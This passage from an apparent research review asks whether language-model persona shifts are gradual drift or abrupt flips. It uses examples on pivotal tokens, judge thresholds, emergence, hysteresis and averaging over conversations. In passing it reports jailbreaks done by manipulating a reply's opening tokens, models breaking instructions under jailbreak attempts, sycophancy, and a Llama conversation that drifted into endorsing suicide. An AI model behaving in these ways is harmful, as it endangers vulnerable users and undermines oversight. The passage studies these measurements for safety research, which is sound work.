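where W is the weight of the outputs outside S divided by the weight inside. With ε = 0.05 and W = 1, the bound is about 0.085. The theorem takes the groups as given, so it cannot show that a model has separate personas. It shows where a transcript becomes committed if the groups exist.

### Experiments on pivotal tokens

Li and colleagues first tested this on sentences with a forced choice, such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship." They had Llama complete five of these in a row. Then they cut the response at different points and resampled the rest. The probability of getting the original answers back jumped exactly at the tokens that settled each choice. This is clear confirmation, but the test was easy because the choice and the token were practically the same thing.

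Their second test used seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with 400 questions from each and 100 resampled endings per cut. A critical window was a place where moving the cut by one step raised the probability of the original final answer by more than 0.5. On a set of mathematics problems, such windows appeared in 42% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5-7B, so most responses had no single step that decisive. On every benchmark and for every model, responses with a critical window were wrong more often than those without one.

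*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) ran a finer test, going token by token through one response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position, the researchers tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model began to write "Mia Sara", and almost all continuations from there ended in that wrong answer.

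Some forks came at words that seemed unimportant. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from none on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names. It was only 7% in a story-writing task, which is closer to playing a character, but that figure counts only changes along the path the model took. The researchers also estimated how likely a response was to avoid every alternative token that would have greatly changed its outcome. This probability averaged 0.27 for stories, so many stories with no abrupt change could easily have turned out differently.

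These experiments show that models commit to answers and endings, but the closest evidence on character comes from jailbreaks. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can jailbreak Llama models by manipulating the first few tokens of a reply. They explain that safe replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, so text without one already looks like the start of a harmful reply. This kind of commitment can be reversed, and fine-tuning on replies that begin badly and then correct themselves makes a return to a safe reply more likely. Whether a persona persists over many turns is a separate question.

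Commitment also affects where a researcher should read token probabilities. In the actress example, the model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, after the transcript had committed to that answer. A researcher who reads "Yes" and "No" probabilities after a long stretch of reasoning may find values close to 0 or 1, even if the two answers were equally likely at the start.

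### Judge cutoffs and all-or-nothing tasks

Scoring also adds thresholds. A judge model might rate each response from 0 for fully misaligned to 100 for fully aligned, and the researcher might count anything below 30 as misaligned. A drop from 31 to 29 then changes the label, while a drop from 95 to 35 does not. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a binary ability as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. That probability can change sharply while the scores move smoothly.

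The sharpness of the change depends on how spread out the scores are. The example below assumes scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of either 5 or 20 points.

| Average score | Share below 30 (standard deviation 5) | Share below 30 (standard deviation 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 31% |
| 35 | 16% | 40% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 84% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |

The average falls by the same amount in both columns. The rate appears to flip when the responses are similar, because they cross the cutoff almost together, and to drift when they vary.

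All-or-nothing tasks produce steep curves because the success probabilities of their steps multiply. If a task requires ten independent steps to succeed, it succeeds 11% of the time at a per-step rate of 0.80, 35% at 0.90, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests that fail a conversation for a single bad reply. With ten replies per conversation, about 10% of conversations fail if each reply has a 1% chance of being bad, and 40% fail if the chance is 5%.

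Commitment weakens this effect because it makes the steps depend on one another. If the first step decided all the others, a task with a per-step success rate of 0.80 would succeed 80% of the time instead of 11%. Multiplying per-reply rates can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how often a conversation stays in character throughout.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated thresholds of this kind at length before they studied personas. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually came from how researchers scored the answers.

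Their model starts from the observation that a language model's average error per token tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. If p is the probability of getting one token right, the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.9 removes 1.5 wrong digits each time, while exact-match accuracy rises from 0.2% to 8% and then to 59%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper, because the weakest model would usually get none of 100 questions right.

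Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both effects on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits, the apparent jumps in accuracy became gradual improvements, and with larger test sets, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely, which is the same cutoff as in greedy decoding. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer.

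Later studies found jumps that remain under graded metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on two sets of exam questions against pre-training loss. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to discontinuities under continuous metrics in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench. For four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula would give a value below their cutoff for emergence, despite the obvious jump.

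The most relevant reply for personas is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which compared models trained to add numbers from different random seeds. It replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously. The models still fell into separate clusters, so exact-match scoring could not have been the only cause of the separation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

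*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring can create a jump, and that it did in several of the best-known cases. Later work shows that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. All of these studies concern abilities, so a claim about personas must separately hold up under a change of metric.

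### Judged text and token probabilities in EMERGE

A recent benchmark provides the tools for such a test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, which measures eight kinds of behavior, such as deception and sycophancy, before and after fine-tuning. It supports four modes of evaluation:

- **Free-form:** the model writes a response, and judge models score it.
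- **A/B choice:** the model sees an aligned and a misaligned answer as lettered options, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the two letters.
- **Sequence:** the researcher compares the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a complete aligned response and a complete misaligned one.
- **Pivotal token:** the model receives a partial response that stops where the two answers diverge, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the next token in each.

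The paper's results come only from the free-form mode. For each prompt, Domingues and colleagues sampled ten responses at a temperature of 1. They scored each response by averaging all the scores the judge could have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking a single score from its output. This made the scores continuous, but they then applied cutoffs. A response entered the analysis only if it scored above 50 for coherence, and it counted as misaligned if its behavior score was below 30.

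They checked these choices by trying 15 combinations of cutoffs, from 30 to 70 for coherence and from 10 to 50 for behavior. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed, and for seven of them the standard deviation of the average shift after fine-tuning was only 3% to 12% of the mean. This would happen if few of the newly misaligned responses scored between 10 and 50. But a judge that tends to give extreme scores would produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence about the responses themselves.

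The three probability modes need no judge, but as Domingues and colleagues define them, they still give a binary result, recording a misaligned preference whenever the misaligned answer is more probable than the aligned one. If fine-tuning raised the misaligned answer's probability from 1% to 45%, the recorded preference would stay the same, and a further rise to 51% would reverse it. A researcher can avoid this cutoff by recording the difference in log-probability instead. In the sequence mode, small differences per token can add up to a large one. A difference of 0.02 per token over 200 tokens totals 4, which makes one response about 55 times as likely as the other.

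Differences between the modes could help locate the cause of a flip. If the log-odds at the pivotal token rose steadily during fine-tuning while the share of misaligned free text jumped, sampling or scoring probably caused the jump. If the log-odds jumped too, the cause would come before sampling. The comparison would be imperfect because researchers write the partial responses in advance, and the model might rarely produce those openings on its own.

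### Which flips survive a graded measure

A flip caused by greedy decoding disappears when the researcher plots the probability of the answer. A flip caused by a cutoff disappears when they plot average judge scores, and a flip caused by an all-or-nothing rule disappears when they plot per-step success rates. The jump at the edge of a plateau remains, because it is already present in the log-odds.

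Commitment is an intermediate case. The probability that the first answer belongs to the villain can change smoothly with steering, so measuring at that point shows no flip. But the finished transcripts fall into two groups, and scoring them on a finer scale will not merge the groups.

Flips that disappear under a graded measure can still matter because people are affected by what a model actually outputs or does. A user usually sees one run, and an agent that can delete a file either deletes it or leaves it alone. If a company deploys a model with greedy decoding, a rise in a token's probability from 49% to 51% can change the response for every user who sends that prompt. If the steps of a task succeed independently, raising the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of completing a ten-step task, such as a cyberattack, from about 60% to about 90%.

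Counting acts has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an increase while the acts are still rare. In the steering example, the first unit of steering raised the villain's probability from 0.2% to 2%. A test of 50 responses would often contain no villainous answers at either rate, but in a million conversations their number would rise from about 2,000 to about 20,000.

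## Two stable states, and how they differ from a steep curve

A logistic curve, however steep, gives one probability for each steering strength. A bistable system has two stable states under the same conditions, and its history determines which one it is in. For example, a light switch that nobody is touching can be up or down. Bistability leads to hysteresis, in which the system switches at a different steering strength when the strength is rising than when it is falling.

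For a language model, the difference would matter most after a harmful persona has appeared. If behavior follows a steep curve, removing the cause also removes the persona. With hysteresis, the persona could remain after conditions returned to normal, and restoring the Assistant would take further intervention.

### A logistic response fed back on itself

The simplest model of bistability feeds the output of a logistic curve back into its input. Let x measure how strongly a model's latest reply expresses a villain persona, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If villainous replies encourage more villainy, the level of the next reply might be σ(kx − c), where k is the strength of the feedback and c is the pull toward the Assistant. The level stops changing when the next reply matches the latest one:

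x = σ(kx − c)

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to describe how conversations between people break down. In that equation, x is the probability that someone tries to repair a misunderstanding.

The number of solutions depends on k. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which is at most 1/4, so the slope of the right-hand side is at most k/4. The left-hand side has a slope of 1. If k is 4 or less, the two sides are equal at only one value of x, and there is one stable level whatever the value of c. If k is above 4, the S-curve is steeper near its middle than the straight line, and for some values of c the two cross three times.

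With k = 6 and c = 3, the curve crosses the line y = x near 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. Near a crossing, each turn multiplies a small disturbance by the curve's slope there, kx(1 − x). The slope is 0.39 at the two outer crossings, so disturbances shrink, and 1.5 at the middle one, so they grow. A reply at 0.45 leads to replies at 0.43, 0.39 and 0.34, and later ones settle near 0.07. If a reply is at 0.55, later ones settle near 0.93.

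A stable level disappears when the curve only just touches the line, which requires kx(1 − x) = 1. For k = 6, this happens at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. Solving the original equation for c gives

c = kx − log(x / (1 − x))

and these two values of x correspond to c = 2.58 and c = 3.42. Both stable levels exist for any c in between. At each end of the range, a stable level meets the unstable one and both vanish, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation.

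The earlier steering example had log-odds of 2m − 6. Setting c = 6 − 2m keeps that expression and adds feedback of 6x. The table shows where the replies settle when a researcher slowly raises the steering strength m from 0 and when they slowly lower it from a high value.

| Steering strength m | c | Level on the way up | Level on the way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
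| 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On the way up, the villain takes over at m = 1.71. On the way down, it persists until m = 1.29.

Weaker feedback makes the curve steeper without creating a second state. It multiplies the slope at the midpoint by 1/(1 − k/4), which is 4 for k = 3 and 40 for k = 3.9. A model with k = 3.9 would seem to flip on any ordinary plot, but it would switch at the same steering strength whether the strength was rising or falling, so a steep curve is not evidence of hysteresis.

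### Where the feedback could come from

An unmodified transformer has no memory beyond its transcript. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that chat software makes a conversation seem continuous by resending the earlier messages to the model with each new one. For a fixed transcript and fixed settings, the model computes the same token probabilities, apart from rounding differences. Experiments that test each steering strength on a fresh prompt therefore can't detect hysteresis, even if it would occur in a continuing conversation.

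Any persistence has to run through the text. One path is the model's own earlier replies, which can commit a transcript to one persona.

Two stable states can also arise through the user's messages. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) mathematically models an assistant that mirrors a user's beliefs, which strengthens them and gives the assistant more to mirror. With enough feedback, a realistic and a delusional belief can both be stable. Litchiowong also extends the single equation to two people who respond to each other with different strengths, k₁ and k₂. A stable state can become unstable only if k₁ × k₂ exceeds 16. A participant with a strength of 3 could not produce two stable states alone, but a partner with a strength of 6 brings the product to 18. If the same holds for people talking to AI models, a test with scripted user messages could miss bistability that a responsive user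 would help create.

Software around the model can add memory too. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), an agent with no stored emotional state followed the same path during a decline in mood and the recovery. Adding a stored state separated the two paths, and giving that state more inertia widened the gap. But such a gap doesn't require two stable states, because any variable that lags behind its cause follows different paths as the cause rises and falls. If there is only one stable state, the gap closes when the cause changes slowly enough.

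Steering can also leave a hidden trace. To save time, models store some of the vectors they compute for earlier tokens. In an unmodified model, software could recompute all of these vectors from the transcript. But Jones (2026) points out in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that steering at every token changes the stored vectors. If a researcher stops steering but keeps those vectors, part of the intervention remains in them, and its effect could be mistaken for hysteresis.

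Jones also proved that a transformer can have two stable patterns under identical conditions. The experiment used the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with a fixed prompt. Instead of choosing one token at each step, the software averaged the input vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed that average back into the model in place of the previous one. At one combination of temperature and steering strength, the model could settle into a cycle of two steps or a cycle of three, depending on where it started. These cycles are loops of text rather than personas, and Jones notes that ordinary generation, with sampled tokens and a growing transcript, is a different system.

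### Carryover from one turn to the next

The best-known evidence against strong feedback comes from Lu and colleagues, who analyzed 15,000 user messages. They found that the latest message predicts a reply's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well but explains only 10% of the variation in its change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If they are right, an ordinary request for help with code should bring a model most of the way back to the Assistant, whereas hysteresis would tend to keep it away.

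The low figure for the change supports this argument less than it seems to. Suppose a model has no memory of its own replies, and the latest message explains 65% of the variation in its position. The change between two replies also depends on the previous message, so if successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain only about 33% of the variation in the change. If the positions predicted from successive messages had a correlation of 0.56, it would explain only 10%. The observed result could therefore come from a model without feedback as well as from one with it.

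The link between the latest message and the model's position is also ambiguous because users respond to what the model writes, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If a romantic reply prompts an affectionate message from the user, that message will predict another romantic reply, even if the model's earlier words are the main cause of that reply.

Other experiments have found some carryover from one answer to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave models series of related questions and labeled each answer for hallucination, refusal or sycophancy. They then added the probability that a behavior appears again if it was in the previous answer to the probability that it stays absent if it was not. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three open-weight models and six datasets, ranging from about 1.1 for hallucination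 to nearly 1.6 for refusal.

In a two-state model of this kind, each turn multiplies the influence of an earlier answer by the sum minus 1. With a sum of 1.31, 31% of the influence remains after one turn and 3% after three. For refusal, about 7% remains after five turns. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, so some of the carryover may also come from the questions. The carryover weakened when they shuffled the topics.

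### Attractors, equilibria and compaction

Researchers often call an end state that conversations repeatedly reach an "attractor". In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a characteristic region of a numerical map of their meaning and style. Repeated runs of selected debates reached similar regions. Claude Haiku, for instance, often ended up commenting on the conversation itself.

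These results suggest that each model has a typical end state. Ko and Geiping did not test whether one model can settle into two different end states under the same conditions, as bistability would require. When two different models debated, most final replies landed partway between the models' usual regions but also shifted considerably in other directions. That looks more like gradual influence than switching, although Ko and Geiping averaged the final replies within each topic before calculating these positions.

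There is also direct evidence for a single stable level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (*Drift No More?*, 2025) measured how far a model's token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for sticking to the user's goal. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing without limit. When it was high, it tended to fall on the next turn. Reminding the model of the goal lowered the estimated steady level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

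But Dongre and colleagues estimated that level by fitting a straight line that predicts the next change in divergence from its current value. A straight line crosses zero only once, so the method would give one steady level even if there were two. Random measurement error would also create some apparent recovery, because a lower reading is likely to follow an unusually high one.

Long coding sessions provide another test, because the software periodically compacts the transcript into a shorter version. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions containing 169 compactions. They copied each session at several points and asked the model in each copy questions unrelated to the task, such as which programming language it liked best. In a new chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. A judge model rated how Assistant-like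 each answer was from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings of answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

Compaction removes much of the transcript, but it changed the gap between the two ratings by only −0.03 on average. This may be because models answer in a less reserved style whenever their context contains real work, as a compacted transcript still does. Other results suggest this simpler explanation rather than a self-sustaining persona state. The shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward, and text from an unrelated coding session caused a comparable shift.

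Ding and colleagues also restored the usual style with one exchange of about 78 tokens, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it an example of a plain answer. This shows that the drifted style was easy to reverse, but it doesn't rule out a second stable state, because a strong enough push can also move a bistable system from one state to the other. The size of the drift is uncertain, because the average gap was positive for some judge models and negative for others. The gap also varied between recent models, from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to almost zero for GPT-6.

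### Slower recovery before a switch

As a system approaches a saddle-node bifurcation, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down and use it as an early warning of abrupt change in ecosystems and other systems. In the worked example, at m = 1.5 on the way up, each turn leaves 39% of a small disturbance, so less than a tenth remains after three turns. At m = 1.70, just before the switch, each turn leaves 87%, and the disturbance takes 17 turns to fall below a tenth. Disturbances therefore accumulate. If equal random shocks hit every turn, the variance of x is about three and a half times as large at m = 1.70 as at m = 1.5, and successive replies become more alike.

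One researcher looked for a rise in variance in an exploratory study of 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of them the model had an instruction never to use contractions, and the other 12 were attempts to jailbreak it. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the researcher classified 20 of these failures as sharp. The failures most often came around turn 10, and variance did not spike before them.

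This result is very weak evidence against a bifurcation, because the researcher recorded activations only every five turns, starting at turn 5. A dialogue that broke around turn 10 had one or two earlier readings, too few to measure a change in variance over time. The result is also weak evidence for a bifurcation, because a change that took four turns could fit between two readings and look instantaneous, and a single "don't" violates a ban on contractions.

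Even frequent readings might miss the warning. In the worked example, the variance at m = 1.6 is only about 19% higher than at m = 1.5, so most of the increase comes just before the switch. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows the same problem in systems with several variables, where the usual signs may appear only very close to the bifurcation. Slowing might also occur in a direction that the researcher's projection leaves out.

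Some switches happen without the system approaching a bifurcation. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes transitions in which a large random fluctuation carries the system out of a state that is still stable. At m = 1.6, for example, the Assistant still recovers quickly from small disturbances, but one unusually villainous reply above 0.40 would start a climb toward 0.95. A single user message could also take a model from far below the switching point to far above it. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) therefore separates how quickly a system recovers within a state from how likely it is to escape that state.

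Slow recovery doesn't prove there are two stable states. With k = 3.9, there is only one stable level, yet a disturbance at the midpoint shrinks by only 2.5% each turn. In a set of 652 conversations between Wikipedia editors, Litchiowong found that variance in several measures of language and emotion rose before breakdowns. The effects were small, and a second dataset gave mixed results. Litchiowong writes that the experiments do not single out the saddle-node model. They also concern people, so at most they suggest what to look for in conversations with language models.

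### The closest evidence for hysteresis

The word "hysteresis" already appears in research on sycophancy. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or told the model to ignore it (a reset). The wrong answer often kept some of the probability it had gained. For Mistral-7B on one set of difficult questions, its probability after the reset was still 66 percentage points higher than in a conversation without pressure. A retraction or a stronger reset instruction restored normal answers in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the earlier conversation restored them in all 14.

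Shnaidman's results show that the effect of pressure can outlast a retraction, but two stable states aren't needed to explain this. The false claims stay in the transcript after the retraction, so the model's input is not the same as it was before the pressure. A model with one fixed response to each transcript would behave the same way. The answers also moved closer to normal as more of the pressure was removed, and returned fully only when all of it was gone. A sudden return partway through would have been better evidence of a switch, although averaging over many questions could hide sudden returns on individual ones.

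*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) tests more directly what makes a change persist. Liu altered a model's activations to switch its output from English to Chinese, then stopped the intervention, and the model usually continued in Chinese. Without any intervention, the model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when given a Chinese opening, and on none when given its usual English opening. Liu concludes that the change persisted because of the text already written, not because of a bistable state inside the model.

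The model and its transcript together could still be bistable, since text in either Chinese or English leads to more text in the same language. Language is an especially easy case for bistability, however, because almost every word shows which language is in use, whereas a villain's answers to ordinary questions may look much like the Assistant's.

A self-sustaining persona should also outlast the text that first caused it. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted new text during the run. When only the last 12,000 characters were kept, 36% of runs ended outside their original group of similar texts after a 400-token insertion. With the full history, about half of the runs stayed outside after an insertion of that size, and 75% to 80% did after 1,500 tokens. Much of the persistence therefore depended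 on keeping the inserted text in the context. Even the 36% is hard to interpret, because two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time.

None of these experiments establishes hysteresis between personas. In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly also judges that existing evidence does not establish it, and proposes comparing how hard it is to leave a behavioral mode with how hard it is to enter. That comparison could miss a bistable system. At m = 1.5 in the worked example, both states are stable, but the Assistant and the villain are equally far from the unstable level at 0.5, so entering and leaving take equal pushes. Raising and lowering the same influence within one conversation would test for hysteresis more directly, because it would show whether the model switches at different points on the way up and on the way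 down.

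## How averaging over discrete personas can look like gradual drift

Any attempt to tell drift from flips, including a search for hysteresis, has to follow individual conversations. If every conversation switches persona in one step, but each does so at a different turn, the average across conversations declines smoothly. Many published curves of persona change are averages across conversations.

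### The mean of a mixture

Suppose every run is in one of two personas, A or B. Runs in A have an average projection of μA, and runs in B have an average of μB. If a share π of the runs is in B (π is a proportion here, not 3.14), the mean over all the runs is

mean = (1 − π)μA + πμB = μA + π(μB − μA)

which changes in a straight line as π changes. If Assistant runs project to 10 and villain runs to 2, the mean is 10 − 8π. When the villain's share rises from 0 to 25% and then to 50%, the mean falls from 10 to 8 and then to 6, although no run projects to 8 or 6. If steering raises the villain's share along a logistic curve, the mean follows the same curve upside down.

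A blend can produce the same means, since the mean would also be 8 if every run moved from 10 to 8. But in the mixture, one user in four talks to a complete villain, while in the blend every user talks to a slightly less typical Assistant. An alarm for means below 7 would not go off in either case, even though a quarter of the conversations in the mixture had already reached 2.

Some researchers average the activations before projecting them onto v. This gives the same result as projecting first, because the dot product of an average activation with v equals the average of the separate dot products. The average activation of a mixture lies on the straight line between the two personas' average activations, and there may be no individual run near it.

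Behavior can also be a mixture, even when the transcript is the same in every run. In Lu and colleagues' conversation with the insider-trading broker, the user asked Qwen for several ordinary explanations, and the projection returned to the Assistant's range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the sampled replies, a 50% rate that describes the set well but no single reply in it.

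### Switches at different turns

Now suppose 100 conversations start at 10, and each drops to 2 in a single step. Ten drop after turn 1, ten more after turn 2, and so on up to turn 10.

| Turn | Conversations at 10 | Conversations at 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 30 | 70 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |

The mean falls by 0.8 each turn, even though each conversation changes only once, dropping by 8. No conversation has a value of 6 at any turn.

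If F(t) is the share of conversations that have switched from 10 to 2 by turn t, the mean is 10 − 8F(t), so the shape of its curve depends on when the conversations switch. If most switch around turn 6, the curve is S-shaped. If each conversation still at 10 has a 20% chance of switching after each turn, the mean falls from 10 to 8.4, 7.1, 6.1 and 5.3, and levels off toward 2. This looks like gradual settling into an equilibrium, but each conversation switches in a single step.

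Averaging can't easily make gradual drift look like a sudden flip. If the same runs are included at every turn, the change in the mean from one turn to the next is the average of the changes in the individual runs, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. For example, if the mean drops by 5 in one turn, at least one run has dropped by 5 or more. An abrupt change in the average is therefore evidence of abrupt changes in individual runs. A gradual change in the average could come from gradual runs, abrupt runs that flip at different turns, or a mix of both.

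### The debate over learning curves

Psychologists have argued about this problem for nearly a century, mostly in research on how animals learn. *Slow or sudden*, a review of that research, traces the concern to a debate in the 1930s. Some researchers thought that animals learn by trial and error, and others thought that they test hypotheses. Krechevsky, who took part in the debate, wrote that valid information about behavior comes "only by studying the actual individual as an individual". In 1956 William Estes warned that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies his warning to people and animals learning to sort objects by a rule. Learners may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the average at each stage combines those who have found it with those who haven't.

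Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) used the warning to argue against a standard theory of conditioning, the kind of learning in which an animal comes to expect food after a signal. In the standard theory, the association grows a little on every trial, with the largest gain on the first. Gallistel and colleagues argued that an animal instead starts responding at full strength once it has enough evidence that the signal predicts food. They examined the records of individual animals from several kinds of experiment and found that responding appeared more abruptly than the standard theory suggests. They argued that the smooth curves in earlier work came from averaging over animals.

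Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, accepted the point about averages and tested it on individual rats. Each rat heard or saw a 30-second signal 360 times over 18 days, and a food pellet followed every time. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. He then fitted each rat's record with a curve that could be either a sudden step or a slow rise. For the 22 rats he analyzed, responding took an average of 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to climb from 10% to 90% of its final rate. The range was 7 to 357 trials, so a few rats may have learned abruptly, but the typical rat didn't. Harris also cites Kehoe and colleagues (2008), who found that the size of a conditioned eyelid response increased continuously in individual rabbits.

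A curve can fit a group's average almost perfectly and still fit each individual poorly. In Harris's rats, a smooth exponential curve accounted for 99% of the variation in the group's daily averages. It accounted for only 30%, on average, of the trial-by-trial variation in single rats, because their responses varied so much from one trial to the next.

To keep averaging from hiding abrupt switches, researchers can line up the records at the point where each individual seems to switch, but this can produce a jump even when no individual switched. Morris and Bouton (2006) used this method with rats and found a sharp jump, and Harris found the same jump in his own data. He then simulated 22 rats whose responding rose smoothly, added random variation to every trial, and ran the same procedure. The simulated rats also showed a jump. The procedure selects for a large increase, so it tends to pick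 a trial on which random variation raised the response.

Studying persona switches this way would create the same problem. For example, the projection might fall steadily by 0.8 a turn over ten turns, with random variation on each turn that has a standard deviation of 1.5. If many such conversations were aligned at their largest one-turn drops, their average would show a drop of about 4 at that point, five times the true rate.

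Individual curves can also be partly gradual and partly abrupt. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 records of people practicing one of four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements in each record. Psychologists had long described such learning with a single smooth curve of diminishing gains, which fits averages well. A series of smooth curves fitted the individual records better, even after a correction for the extra parameters. Performance typically dipped briefly where two curves met, then rose above its earlier level. Estes's warning therefore doesn't justify assuming sudden change by default. Whether individuals learn gradually or suddenly has differed between tasks, and researchers have had to examine individual records to find out. The question is still open for some tasks. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn repeated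 lists, treats gradual learning as an assumption that rests on aggregated data.

### Averaged trajectories on the Assistant Axis

The best-known curves of persona drift come from Lu and colleagues, who had another language model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They invented five users for each domain and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per domain, of up to 15 turns each. For each turn, they averaged the activations over the response tokens and over the conversations that reached it, then projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. They left out turns reached by fewer than ten conversations.

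In coding and writing conversations, the averages stayed within the Assistant's range. In the therapy-like and philosophical ones, they fell much lower. This difference between domains is well supported, since it appeared with Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and with each of the three models that played the user. But the averages don't show how individual conversations changed. The therapy conversations might all have declined together, or each might have dropped suddenly at a different turn. Some might also have stayed within the Assistant's range throughout while others moved far from it.

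The average can also drift without any conversation changing, because conversations vary in length. Suppose 50 conversations stay at 10 throughout and 50 stay at 2, for a mean of 6. If 40 of those at 10 end early because the user has what they came for, the mean of the remaining 60 is 3.3. Leaving out turns with fewer than ten conversations removes the most erratic averages but doesn't correct for this effect. Even with exactly ten conversations left, one conversation dropping from 10 to 2 would lower the mean by 0.8, as much as a whole turn of drift in the earlier example.

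The curves for single conversations are better evidence of gradual change. The projection declined slowly in the conversation where Llama ended up endorsing suicide, and averaging across conversations can't explain that decline. But Lu and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate harmful drift, so the curves don't show how common a slow decline is.

Each point on those curves is also an average over the tokens in a reply. Suppose each reply starts in the Assistant's voice, at 10, and switches partway through to a romantic companion's voice, at 2. If the switch comes after 90% of the tokens in the first reply, 70% in the second and 50% in the third, the averages are 9.2, 7.6 and 6.0. The conversation then appears to drift, although every token belongs to one persona or the other. There is no sign that this happened in Llama's case, but a curve with one point per reply can't rule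 it out.

Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message predicts the projection doesn't settle whether the drift is gradual or discrete either. If coding questions always led to a projection of 10 and emotional disclosures always led to 2, the message would predict the projection very well, even though no projections fell between those values. A plot of the individual projections at each turn would be much more informative than the regression or the averaged curve, because it would show whether any fell in the middle of the range.

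### How pooled prompts flatten a steep response

Averaging over prompts can hide a flip in the same way as averaging over turns. Here the variable is the steering strength m, and each prompt has its own threshold θ, the strength at which the villain's answer becomes as likely as the Assistant's. If the readout for a single prompt is logistic with slope a, the probability is

p = σ(a(m − θ))

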